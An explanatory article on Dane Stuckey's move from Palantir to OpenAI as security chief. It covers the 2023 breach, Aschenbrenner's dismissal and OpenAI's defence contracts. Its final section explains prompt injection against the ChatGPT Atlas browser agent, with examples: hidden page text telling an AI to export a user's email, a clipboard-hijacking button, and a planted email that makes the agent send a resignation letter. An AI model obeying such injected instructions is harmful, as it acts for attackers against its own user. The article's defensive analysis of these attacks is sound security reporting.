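# Dane Stuckey's appointment as OpenAI's chief information security officer in 2024

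## The appointment and Stuckey's earlier career

Dane Stuckey joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, as chief information security officer (CISO) in October 2024. A CISO is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's systems, data and people from attack. Stuckey had spent a decade at Palantir, a data analytics company with many government and military contracts, and had been its CISO, as Lazzaro (2024) noted in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*.

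Stuckey announced the appointment in a post on X late on Tuesday 15 October. "Security is germane to OpenAI's mission," they wrote, in a passage that SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* reproduced. Stuckey said OpenAI had to meet "the highest standards for compliance, trust, and security" because it had hundreds of millions of users to protect, wanted democratic institutions to get the most out of the technology, and was trying to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the hire in a separate post and called Stuckey "a genuine expert and great leader", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024).

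The CISO of any large consumer internet company could have given the first reason. The other two are more specific to OpenAI, and the third depends on what an AI company has that an ordinary software company doesn't.

### What an AI company has to protect

In a job advert for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, OpenAI describes its security team as protecting its "technology, people, and products". That includes user data, such as conversations, uploaded files and account details, and internal research, such as training methods and unpublished results, which could save a competitor or a foreign government a lot of time and money.

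The third asset is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves. Weights are stored as files, so anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without any restrictions and monitoring that OpenAI applies on its own servers. A company has no way to recall weights once they are stolen.

OpenAI can't lock the weights away completely either, because researchers need to work on the models and servers have to run them for customers. The same advert lists "enabling researchers" among the security team's principles. Much of the problem is therefore insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals from or harms the organisation.

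Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* in June 2024 that confidential computing for GPUs, the chips that train and run large models, could become an important layer of defence for AI services. Confidential computing uses hardware to shield data even while a chip is working on it. Digital Watch's *Dane Stuckey joins OpenAI as it boosts security for AI technologies* reported that OpenAI was also advertising for a head of trusted compute and cryptography around the time of Stuckey's appointment.

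### One title, two people

News outlets disagreed about what job Stuckey had taken. Bloomberg reported that Stuckey would be co-CISO, sharing the role with Knight, whom OpenAI had promoted to it in September. McKay also used "co-CISO" in *Former Palantir CISO Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI*. SecurityWeek and the German technology site heise, in *From Palantir to OpenAI*, called Stuckey CISO and Knight head of security.

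Knight's history resolves most of this disagreement. He trained as an electrical engineer and came to security through research on wireless systems. He joined OpenAI in 2020 as its first security hire, and told OpenSSF that he had been building its security, privacy and IT programmes ever since, under the title head of security. Silicon UK's *More OpenAI Exec Departures Amid Fundraising, Restructuring* reported that in September 2024 the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two other senior people resigned, and Altman announced several appointments at once, including Knight's. In a post quoted in The Mainstream's *OpenAI promotes Matthew Knight to the position of CISO*, Altman wrote that Knight had "already served in this capacity for a long time". The promotion therefore changed Knight's title more than his job, and within weeks Stuckey arrived with the same title.

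Both were probably CISO, with Knight keeping the older title as well. In a December 2025 podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *The AI That Found A Bug In The World's Most Audited Code* (2025), Knight described his old job as "CISO and head of security". A later Montana State University biography of Stuckey and a National Cryptologic Foundation biography of Knight both give the title as just "Chief Information Security Officer". "Co-CISO" seems to describe the arrangement accurately, but probably neither of them used it much as a title.

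It is much less clear how Stuckey and Knight divided the work. OpenAI does not seem to have published a division of duties, and Stuckey's post, as reported, said only that the two would work alongside each other. Heise wrote that Stuckey would be responsible specifically for the security of AI models and systems, but this fits badly with Knight's account from four months earlier. Knight told OpenSSF that he spent most of his time on security engineering and on building the systems for developing and deploying advanced AI, which is more or less the area heise assigned to Stuckey. The National Cryptologic Foundation biography describes Knight, as CISO, as leading security, privacy, IT engineering and research, which would leave little for Stuckey to lead. Techzine guessed that Stuckey would need to brush up on AI with Knight's help, since developing AI was not Palantir's core business.

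The arrangement was short. Knight said on the December 2025 podcast that he had joined in June 2020 and held the security post for five years, so he would have changed jobs around mid-2025, about eight months after Stuckey arrived. A 2025 conference page, Fordham University's *Fireside Chat*, lists him as vice president of security products. In that job he led Aardvark, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities in code and proposes fixes. He left OpenAI in January 2026. Storyboard18's *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years* (2026) describes him as CISO when he left, which contradicts his own account from the month before.

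### Education and the years at Palantir

Stuckey has a Bachelor of Business Administration in infrastructure assurance from the University of Texas at San Antonio. The degree emphasized digital forensics, the recovery and analysis of evidence from computers and networks, according to a profile on The Org, a directory of company staff. Stuckey also has a master's degree in information security engineering from the SANS Technology Institute, according to Montana State University.

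Before Palantir, Stuckey worked in the "Commercial, Government, and Intelligence Community sectors", according to his profile on The Org, which doesn't name the employers. Digital Watch says he joined Palantir in 2014, and SecurityWeek reports that he spent more than ten years there in senior security roles, including more than six as CISO. He probably became CISO in late 2017 or in 2018, counting back from October 2024.

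The "over a decade" of experience often cited in accounts of Stuckey's career appears to include the years at Palantir. The phrase appears in The Org's profile, which reads like Palantir's own biography of its CISO and describes Stuckey in the present tense as holding that post, so the decade includes time at Palantir. McKay also describes the experience as "including" the Palantir years. The Montana State biography, written after the move to OpenAI, gives a total of over 15 years, which leaves about five before the ten at Palantir. If Stuckey had worked a full decade before 2014, the total would have been more than 20 years by the time of the move, and the biography would probably not say "over 15."

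The profile on The Org also describes more hands-on work than is usual in an executive's biography, though companies write such profiles to flatter. It says that Stuckey, as CISO, still went on call to investigate threats to the company, and led a team whose purpose was to "make the lives of creative, persistent, and sophisticated adversaries insufferable". McKay reports that Stuckey banned Android devices at Palantir after the discovery of a hidden app on Google's Pixel phones that might have been a security risk. McKay also describes Stuckey as a vocal advocate for open-source defensive tools.

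### How Palantir's team wrote its alerts

Stuckey's biographies repeatedly mention incident response and detection engineering. Incident response means detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from security breaches. Detection engineering means designing, testing and maintaining the rules that alert a security team to suspicious activity. The two jobs depend on each other because responders can't investigate activity the rules miss, and too many alerts wear them out.

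Palantir's incident response team published its Alerting and Detection Strategy framework with a 2017 copyright notice. The full text, available on uithub, credits the team and names no individual. Stuckey worked in information security at Palantir at the time and led the function soon afterwards, but that is not enough to attribute the framework to Stuckey, so it is better evidence of how the team operated.

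The team wrote it because its engineers had been putting alerts into service without documentation or peer review. Some of these alerts became known as poor, and people started ignoring them. The team's solution was a template with nine sections, which an engineer must complete in full before an alert goes live.

One of the six worked examples covers privileged groups in Active Directory, the Microsoft service that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions on Windows networks. Membership in a group such as Domain Admins gives an account sweeping control over the network, so an attacker who has broken into an ordinary account has good reason to add an account to one of these groups.

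The engineer starts with the goal, in a plain sentence: detect changes to privileged groups that could indicate malicious or unexpected administrative activity. Next comes a category from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that the team can see which techniques its alerts cover well and which they barely cover. The strategy itself has only three steps:

- Collect the Windows logs that record changes to groups.
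- Compare each change against a list of privileged groups.
- Raise an alert on anything unusual.

The next section gives technical background for responders who don't know the subject. For example, it explains that event code 4728 means someone has added a member to a certain type of group, and it lists the six built-in groups that the rule covers.

The blind spots are probably the most instructive part. For the alert to fire, the network's servers have to log the change and forward the log to a collection server. That server has to pass it to the SIEM, where the security team stores and searches its logs, and the SIEM has to index it. If any of these steps fails, the team gets no alert and may assume that nothing has changed. The alert will also miss changes to a sensitive group that nobody put on the list. It won't catch an attacker who hijacks an account already in a privileged group,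 or a dishonest administrator who misuses existing powers, because neither has to change a group's membership. The team needs other rules to catch the misuse of power that an account already has.

False positives can occur when administrators change these groups in the course of normal work, or when automatic scripts remove people who have left the company. Engineers are supposed to filter out the harmless cases they know about. If they still can't reduce the number of false alarms, the framework recommends breaking up the alert, reworking it or discarding it.

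Validation means setting the alert off on purpose. In this example, the engineer runs a short script that adds an account to the Account Operators group and then removes it. If no alert appears, the engineer has found a failure in the chain before an attacker did. The engineer also assigns high priority to alerts for additions to a built-in group and low priority to alerts for removals.

The last section covers what the responder should do when the alert fires. They check which group changed, who made the change and whom it added. They escalate to a security incident if the person who made the change lacks the right level of authority or the added account is brand new. They also look for a ticket or an announcement that explains the change. If there is none, they contact the person whose account made it, and escalate if that person knows nothing about it. The work then becomes incident response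 and digital forensics, which Stuckey studied.

A template can't show whether the team was good at this. The one outside account is McGuire (2018), *Announcing Our Formal Partnership with Palantir*. McGuire runs SpecterOps, a security company that Palantir paid to attack its network as a test. He was announcing a business partnership, so he had good reason to be complimentary, and he doesn't mention Stuckey. Still, much of what he describes is Palantir catching his own staff, which is an unlikely thing for the head of a security company to advertise.

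In one case the SpecterOps testers used Kerberoasting, a technique in which an attacker obtains a ticket for a service on a Windows network and uses it to guess the password of the account behind that service. An outside researcher had recently published a way to detect this, and Palantir's team quickly turned it into a working alert. They caught the testers and had enough other data to reconstruct how far they had got. In the other case the testers recorded keystrokes on Apple computers, which had worked for them on earlier jobs. A monitoring tool on Palantir's Macs had just gained the ability to report a component that many such keyloggers use. Palantir's engineers followed their own framework to write an alert for it, which also caught the testers. McGuire's colleague Chris Ross then built a keylogger that avoided the component, and SpecterOps shared the technique with Palantir so that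 its team could work on detecting it.

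## The 2023 breach, government work and readings of the hire

In his announcement, Stuckey explained why security mattered to OpenAI, but not why OpenAI had hired a CISO from Palantir. One possible reason is that OpenAI was repairing its security after a hacker got into its internal messaging systems in 2023. Another is that OpenAI wanted government and military customers, of which Palantir has many.

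### What the hacker reached

The breach happened early in 2023, but the public only learned of it in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it. The article, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), relies mostly on two anonymous people familiar with the incident.

According to them, the hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies. The hacker took no information about customers or partners and did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI, so apparently stole no model weights.

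OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. In their view the hacker was acting alone and had no known links to any foreign state, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security.

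That second decision depended on the executives being right about who the hacker was. The Times did not report how they reached their view. The FBI might have been able to check it, but OpenAI didn't ask it to.

Some employees feared that China or another foreign adversary could steal technology that might one day endanger US national security, and they questioned how seriously OpenAI took security.

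### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, took this concern to OpenAI's board, arguing in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights and key algorithmic secrets from foreign actors. His criticism went well beyond the breach, in which the hacker does not seem to have come close to accessing the weights.

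Aschenbrenner had already written the memo when "a major security incident" led him to share it with the board, according to thezvi's summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*. The incident was probably the 2023 breach, since the Times noted he had alluded to it on a podcast. He says OpenAI's human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

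OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and accounts of the reason conflict. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, told the Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of the claims he had made since. Transformer reported that, according to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI told him it fired him partly for raising security concerns with the board and partly for sharing a document it considered sensitive. He denies that the document was sensitive. In the interview, which NDTV also quoted, he described it as a brainstorming document on preparedness, safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. According to Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, The Information reported a different allegation, that he had leaked information to journalists.

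Outsiders can't settle why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, but whatever the reason, his memo means that the board had heard a serious complaint about security from inside the company before Stuckey arrived. It doesn't establish that the complaint was correct. Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety, not on the security team, and OpenAI does not seem to have published the memo.

Knight, who ran security throughout this period, described OpenAI's security more favourably to the Times. "We started investing in security years before ChatGPT," he said. He also defended hiring from abroad, though he said it "comes with some risks, and we need to figure those out". Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to reject people because of their nationality, so it has to manage insider threat mainly by limiting and monitoring what its staff can access.

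### Was OpenAI repairing its security?

The circumstances fit this explanation fairly well. Stuckey arrived three months after the Times article. In the same week as that article, the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito showed that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations as unencrypted text, a flaw that OpenAI then fixed, as Morris reported. Stuckey also specialises in incident response and digital forensics, skills a company would want more of after a breach.

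But most of the journalists who covered the appointment didn't explain it this way. Bloomberg, SecurityWeek, McKay, Lazzaro and Hill's *OpenAI Appoints New Chief Information Security Officer* don't mention the breach. McKay came closest, writing that OpenAI was strengthening its security infrastructure amid rapid growth and "increasing scrutiny of AI technologies". Bloomberg presented the hire as the latest change in OpenAI's leadership after the September departures. The link between the breach and Stuckey's hiring is therefore an inference from the timing and Stuckey's background. Neither OpenAI nor Stuckey appears to have made that link publicly.

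SecurityWeek instead cited two changes on OpenAI's board as background. In late May 2024, OpenAI created a safety and security committee to advise the full board on "critical safety and security decisions". In June, Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, joined both the board and the committee. He had led the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and US Cyber Command until earlier that year. According to Fortune (2024), the committee replaced a safety team that OpenAI had disbanded after several of its leaders quit, so OpenAI had reasons for creating it that were unrelated to hackers.

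Both changes came before the Times article, so OpenAI can't have been reacting to the publicity. It could still have been reacting to the breach, which its executives had known about for more than a year. In the passage SecurityWeek quoted about Nakasone's appointment, OpenAI said he would help it understand how AI could strengthen cybersecurity by detecting and responding to threats quickly. That purpose is only partly relevant to the breach, because it concerns defenders in general at least as much as OpenAI's own defences.

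The timing also counts against reading the hire as a direct response to the breach. Stuckey arrived about 18 months after the all-hands meeting, which is slow for an emergency response. OpenAI had also promoted Knight only a month earlier, which would be odd if it blamed its existing security leadership for the breach. OpenAI was more likely expanding a security programme that it considered sound but too small. The breach and the criticism may have added some urgency, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would probably have needed a second senior security executive anyway.

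### The case that OpenAI wanted government customers

Lazzaro made this case in Fortune two days after Stuckey's announcement, starting with Palantir's reputation. The company, which Peter Thiel co-founded, has drawn criticism for its surveillance and predictive policing technologies and for its contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement to track undocumented immigrants. Palantir also took up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that thousands of Google employees protested in 2018.

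Palantir's reputation helps explain why the hire attracted attention, but it is weak evidence of why OpenAI chose Stuckey. His published biographies describe defending Palantir's own systems and do not mention selling its software to armies or police forces.

OpenAI's policy on military use is better evidence. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that OpenAI then rewrote the policies and removed "military and warfare" without announcing the removal. The new version still barred users from harming themselves or others, and still gave developing or using weapons as an example. Read literally, however, it no longer stopped an army from using ChatGPT for work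 such as processing purchase orders.

OpenAI said it had wanted to make the policies clearer. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company also wanted to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission". He gave the example of working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said these tools would protect open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on, and that it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such work.

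Critics thought the new wording permitted much more than that. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security company Trail of Bits, said the wording put flexibility and compliance with the law ahead of safety. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University, said it could let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work didn't directly involve developing weapons. She considered it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it. Felix declined to tell The Intercept whether the remaining rule against harm covered all military use.

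Nine months before it hired Stuckey, OpenAI said publicly that it wanted some national security work. This is probably the strongest part of Lazzaro's case.

Lazzaro next cited OpenAI's partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps government agencies buy from private companies. The deal gave OpenAI access to CHESS, a purchasing programme that makes it easier for the Pentagon to buy technology, according to Inside Telecom's *OpenAI, Carahsoft Partner for AI in Defense Industry Contracts*. This access did not mean the Pentagon had bought anything from OpenAI, and Lazzaro could not point to many sales. OpenAI was not named as a contractor on any of the Defense Department's 83 active generative AI contracts at the time. Lazzaro suggested that OpenAI's work might be hidden under other companies' names. This is possible, but the absence of OpenAI's name is not evidence for it.

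In August 2024, Microsoft and Palantir offered their combined products to US defence and intelligence agencies. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Palantir Aim to Sell AI to US Defense, Spy Agencies* (2024) reported that Palantir would connect its products to Microsoft's government cloud and use OpenAI's GPT-4 there, including for top-secret work. The companies expected government staff to use the products for logistics, contracting and planning.

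Stuckey was still Palantir's CISO when Palantir and Microsoft announced this offer. *Microsoft's new alliance and Anduril's sky-high $14 billion valuation* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Microsoft supplied the OpenAI models. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and resells its software, so Palantir could obtain GPT-4 without dealing with OpenAI directly, although the timing makes the offer look like a connection between Stuckey's old and new employers. None of these reports says that Stuckey worked on the offer.

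Lazzaro cautioned that Stuckey's hiring, by itself, "could just be that—a new hire". McKay wrote that OpenAI was reportedly seeking closer ties with the Defense Department, and said only that Stuckey's Palantir experience "could prove valuable" there.

Stuckey's announcement mentions "democratic institutions", which also gives the government explanation some support. Government agencies are the most obvious fit for that phrase, though it could also cover courts, parliaments and public universities. OpenAI uses similar language in announcements unrelated to Stuckey, so the phrase may reflect the company's vocabulary more than the duties of its CISO.

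### Government work since the hire

OpenAI's government business was small but growing in 2024. That year it hired Felipe Millon, who had worked on federal sales at Amazon, and agreed a limited partnership with the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory would use ChatGPT Enterprise for administrative work and basic coding, which FedScoop described as the product's first partnership within the Defense Department. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, recounts that OpenAI agreed later in 2024 to combine its systems with data on drone threats held by the defence company Anduril.

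In June 2025 OpenAI gathered its public-sector work into a programme named OpenAI for Government. Its first contract was a Defense Department pilot worth up to $200 million. OpenAI (2025) emphasised administrative uses, such as helping service members get health care, along with cyber defence. The Pentagon described the contract more broadly, as developing prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025). An offer running from 14 August 2025 to 30 September 2026 let any federal agency buy an OpenAI package through Carahsoft, according to Carahsoft's *OpenAI Federal Government Purchase Guide*.

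A larger step came in February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, sets three limits:

- no mass domestic surveillance
- no directing of autonomous weapons
- no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit systems

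OpenAI said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of the software that enforces these limits, and involve its own security-cleared staff. The contract otherwise allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes". On 2 March OpenAI announced more wording against domestic surveillance, and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof the contract would hold to these limits. OpenAI did publish some of the contract's language, but outsiders can't see how the department uses the models on a classified network.

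OpenAI also said it had originally stayed out of classified work because its "safeguards and systems" weren't ready. The statement is mainly about preventing the military from misusing the models and has little to do with protecting OpenAI from intruders, so it is weak evidence of a connection to Stuckey.

In July 2026 OpenAI published principles stating that its government partnerships should reinforce democratic accountability, meaningful human judgment and the rule of law, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security Role, Reuters Reports* (2026). On 2 November it announced that Dan Driscoll, a former US Army Secretary, would become its senior counselor for national security modernization, a new post. Driscoll had left the Pentagon two months earlier, after tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to OpenAI, he will advise on how AI can strengthen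 national security and cybersecurity, with a particular focus on US allies, and help the company's teams understand what security institutions need. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* that the appointment builds on Daybreak, a cyber resilience programme that OpenAI has opened to Ukraine and pitched to US utilities.

### What the later growth says about the motive

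Lazzaro was right about where OpenAI was heading, but that doesn't mean Lazzaro or anyone else correctly identified why OpenAI hired Stuckey. OpenAI had changed its policy, signed up with Carahsoft and put Nakasone on its board before Stuckey arrived, and it would very likely have pursued the later contracts under a different CISO. Its rival Anthropic had an agreement for classified work before OpenAI did, so government demand explains much of the growth. If OpenAI would have won these contracts anyway, they are weak evidence of why it hired Stuckey in October 2024.

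Driscoll's appointment is a useful comparison because OpenAI said why it hired him. His title, duties and previous job all concern national security institutions. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that the appointment continued a trend of "hiring significant government officials" to strengthen OpenAI's relationship and business with government. Rogelberg cites Nakasone as an earlier example but doesn't mention Stuckey. Stuckey came from a private company, and OpenAI would need someone in his job even if it had no government customers.

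OpenAI could also have had both motives, since much of the same security work serves both. An agency that handles secrets will want a supplier that can keep intruders out, detect those who get in, and limit what its own employees can access. OpenAI needs to do these things anyway to protect its research and model weights, and Aschenbrenner complained that it did them badly. A CISO who had worked at Palantir could help with the defences and also reassure government buyers.

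Nakasone's appointment shows how hard it is to separate OpenAI's security work from its interest in defence. SecurityWeek mentioned him in 2024 as background to the security work, and Rogelberg mentioned him two years later as evidence of the interest in defence. Hill cited his appointment and OpenAI's work with the Defense Department in the same sentence, as examples of the company's security initiatives.

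## Stuckey's public statements on prompt injection and user data

On 21 October 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its experimental "agent mode" let ChatGPT read web pages, click and type on a user's behalf. The next day Stuckey wrote a long post on X about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker instead of the user.

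OpenAI's launch announcement had said little about prompt injection. The British programmer Simon Willison, who has followed such attacks for years, complained that it mostly referred readers to documentation for an earlier product. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) called Stuckey's post the most detailed account he had seen and quoted most of it. When Fortune asked OpenAI for comment, the company pointed to the same post, so the post was in effect OpenAI's position as well as Stuckey's.

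### How a browser agent mistakes text for an instruction

A browser agent has to read the words on a page to decide what to click next, whereas an ordinary browser only displays them. The agent's language model receives the user's request and the page's contents together as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material to read. Anyone can put instructions on a web page, and the model may follow them because it has learned to follow instructions in plain language.

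*Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) gives the example of a web page containing an instruction for any visiting AI to open the user's email in a new tab and export every message to the attacker. If the instruction were in white text on a white background, a person would not see it, but the agent would still read it.

The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the agent can access. Atlas's agent worked inside the user's browser, where the user might be signed in to email, a bank and an employer's systems. Srini Devadas, a professor at MIT, told Nolan that an assistant needs the user's data and privileges to be useful, and that if attackers trick it, "it is as if you were tricked".

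### The defences in Stuckey's post

Stuckey wrote that OpenAI's long-term goal was for people to trust the agent with their browser as they would trust their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend". Willison objected that he would lend a friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, and that an AI system faces none.

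Stuckey wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that attackers would spend significant time and resources finding ways to fool the agent. Stuckey then listed what OpenAI had done about the problem.

Before the launch, OpenAI carried out "extensive red-teaming", which means attacking its own product to find weaknesses it can fix. Such testing can't rule out remaining weaknesses. Stuckey gave no figures for how many attacks the testers tried or how many worked.

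OpenAI had also trained the model by rewarding it for ignoring malicious instructions. Such training makes the model less likely to obey an attacker but doesn't guarantee that it won't. In a point-by-point reply on the blog mbgsec, a security researcher called such training "mostly wasted effort". About 18 months earlier, OpenAI had announced Instruction Hierarchy, a method of training models to prioritize instructions from some sources over others. The researcher asserted from experience that it had no impact on attackers, but gave no measurements.

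The third item was "overlapping guardrails and safety measures", with new systems to detect and block attacks. How much the layers help depends on whether an attack that gets past one tends to fail at the next, and Stuckey didn't describe them in enough detail for an outsider to judge. At Palantir, Stuckey's colleagues used an alerting template that required engineers to write down each rule's blind spots. In the Atlas post, Stuckey admits that the defences as a whole can fail but mostly doesn't say where each one does.

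Logged-out mode is different because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. The agent works without the user's credentials, so a hijacked agent can't read the user's email. It could still do harm, such as recommending the wrong product, which Stuckey named as a possible aim of attackers. Logged-out mode can't do anything that needs an account. The mbgsec researcher liked the mode but doubted that people would use it when logged-in mode was just as easy to reach.

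Stuckey advised using logged-in mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. They wrote that adding ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer than asking the agent to review emails and "take whatever actions are needed". The scope of the task probably matters more here than the site's reputation, since a trusted email service delivers messages from anyone. Willison thought it unfair to leave such security decisions to users at all.

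The last defence, watch mode, was for sensitive sites. It would alert the user and make the agent pause if the user moved away from the tab. This lets a person stop a hijacked agent if they are paying attention and watch mode switches on. Willison tried GitHub, a site for storing code, and an online bank, and on both the agent carried on after he had switched to another application. Although this was one person's quick test, and Stuckey hadn't said which sites counted as sensitive, it is the only check of watch mode that either critic reported.

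### Why 99% is a failing grade

Willison's main objection was that in application security "99% is a failing grade". If Atlas blocked each attack 99% of the time, and the result of one attempt didn't affect the next, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 99% is Willison's figure of speech, not a measurement of Atlas.

The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then 0.99^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^*n*. This is about 10% for 10 attempts and about 63% for 100. Blocking 99.9% of attacks would only raise the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance to 1,000, and sending another email takes almost no effort.

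This is also the best argument for the rapid response systems that Stuckey said OpenAI had prioritised. If OpenAI notices a campaign after 10 attempts and blocks the rest, the attacker's chance of at least one success drops from 63% to 10%, even though the model is no better at resisting. Willison liked this part of the post because OpenAI runs the service centrally and can monitor all its users for new attack patterns, so a successful attack should work only briefly. This doesn't protect the first people attacked, and an attack aimed at a single person may never look like a campaign.

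Real attempts aren't independent, though, and this changes the picture in two ways:

- Copies of an attack tend to succeed or fail together. Imagine that one malicious text in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks a text at random and sends it to 100 people has only a 1% chance of success, but success means 100 victims. The average is one victim, just as it was with independent attempts, but the harm comes all at once.
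- Attackers learn. They can try texts on their own copy of the browser until one works, and only then send it to anybody. By that point the chance of success may be close to 100%, and OpenAI may have seen nothing unusual.

The second is closer to what Willison meant, since he argued that a motivated attacker will find any way past the guardrails, however obscure. The mbgsec researcher went further and said that attackers now automatically generate an endless supply of working prompts, so blocking one more is "a PR strategy". This seems too dismissive, because Stuckey wrote about blocking attack campaigns, and a campaign may have other features that OpenAI can block, such as the address it sends stolen data to. But if the researcher is right about the supply of prompts, blocking known ones won't protect anyone for long.

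### Releasing a product with a known flaw

Stuckey's candour leaves OpenAI open to the criticism that it released the browser knowing that the problem was unsolved. Willison had written that the risks of Atlas felt "insurmountably high". Within days, users demonstrated working attacks. In one that Nolan described, a button on a web page secretly replaced the contents of the user's clipboard when the agent clicked it, so that the user might later paste a link to a phishing site.

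There is a good case for the disclosure. People can't choose sensibly between logged-in and logged-out mode without knowing why the choice matters. Withholding the information would hardly have slowed attackers, because researchers had been discussing prompt injection publicly for three years. Stuckey's description of watch mode also allowed Willison to test it the same day.

Disclosing the risks is a weaker defence of the release. George Chalhoub, an assistant professor at University College London, told Nolan that most people who download these browsers don't understand what they are sharing, and a post on X was unlikely to reach many of them. OpenAI could have launched the agent with only logged-out mode, which would have removed most of the danger but also many of the features people wanted.

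Stuckey came closest to answering this at the end of the post, writing that technology, society and the approach to risk have to "co-evolve", and comparing prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, when people had to learn responsible habits. Willison replied that the average user never learned to avoid viruses, and that they have been controlled much better on phones, which tightly restrict what software can do. The mbgsec researcher accepted the comparison but concluded that lists of bad prompts would fail, as antivirus software had. Willison and the researcher both preferred limits that hold even when the user or the model makes a mistake.

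### OpenAI's later defences

Two months later, OpenAI was more pessimistic about solving prompt injection. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December, compares prompt injection to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI still aimed to make its agent as trustworthy as a colleague. The two positions are compatible, since competent colleagues sometimes fall for scams too, but a trick that fools one copy of an agent may fool many others.

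Most of the post is about an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained on its own successes and failures (reinforcement learning). The attacker writes a malicious text, and a simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker revises and retests the text several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI hopes to find attacks before outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

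In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email, treats its contents as instructions, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released it to all Atlas users. The company also reported that the attacker had found strategies that OpenAI's human red-teaming had missed, which shows the limits of the testing Stuckey had cited in October. The post doesn't give the share of attacks that succeeded before or after the update, so it doesn't show how much safer the agent became.

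Stuckey also said that OpenAI was "investing heavily in automated red teaming, reinforcement learning, and rapid response loops" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Nolan that such work catches obvious failures but does not address the underlying problem. He wanted much clearer boundaries on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow.

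OpenAI partly met the critics' call for hard limits in February 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the setting switches off features an attacker could use to extract data. ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. An attacker may still fool the model, but the model has fewer ways to send data to the attacker. Lockdown Mode also turns off agent mode completely, so users lose the browser agent along with its risks.

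OpenAI first offered the setting to organisations, saying most users didn't need it, then began extending it to personal accounts in June. For everyone else, it put "Elevated Risk" labels on certain features in ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding tool Codex, and acknowledged that the industry's defences didn't yet fully address some of the risks.

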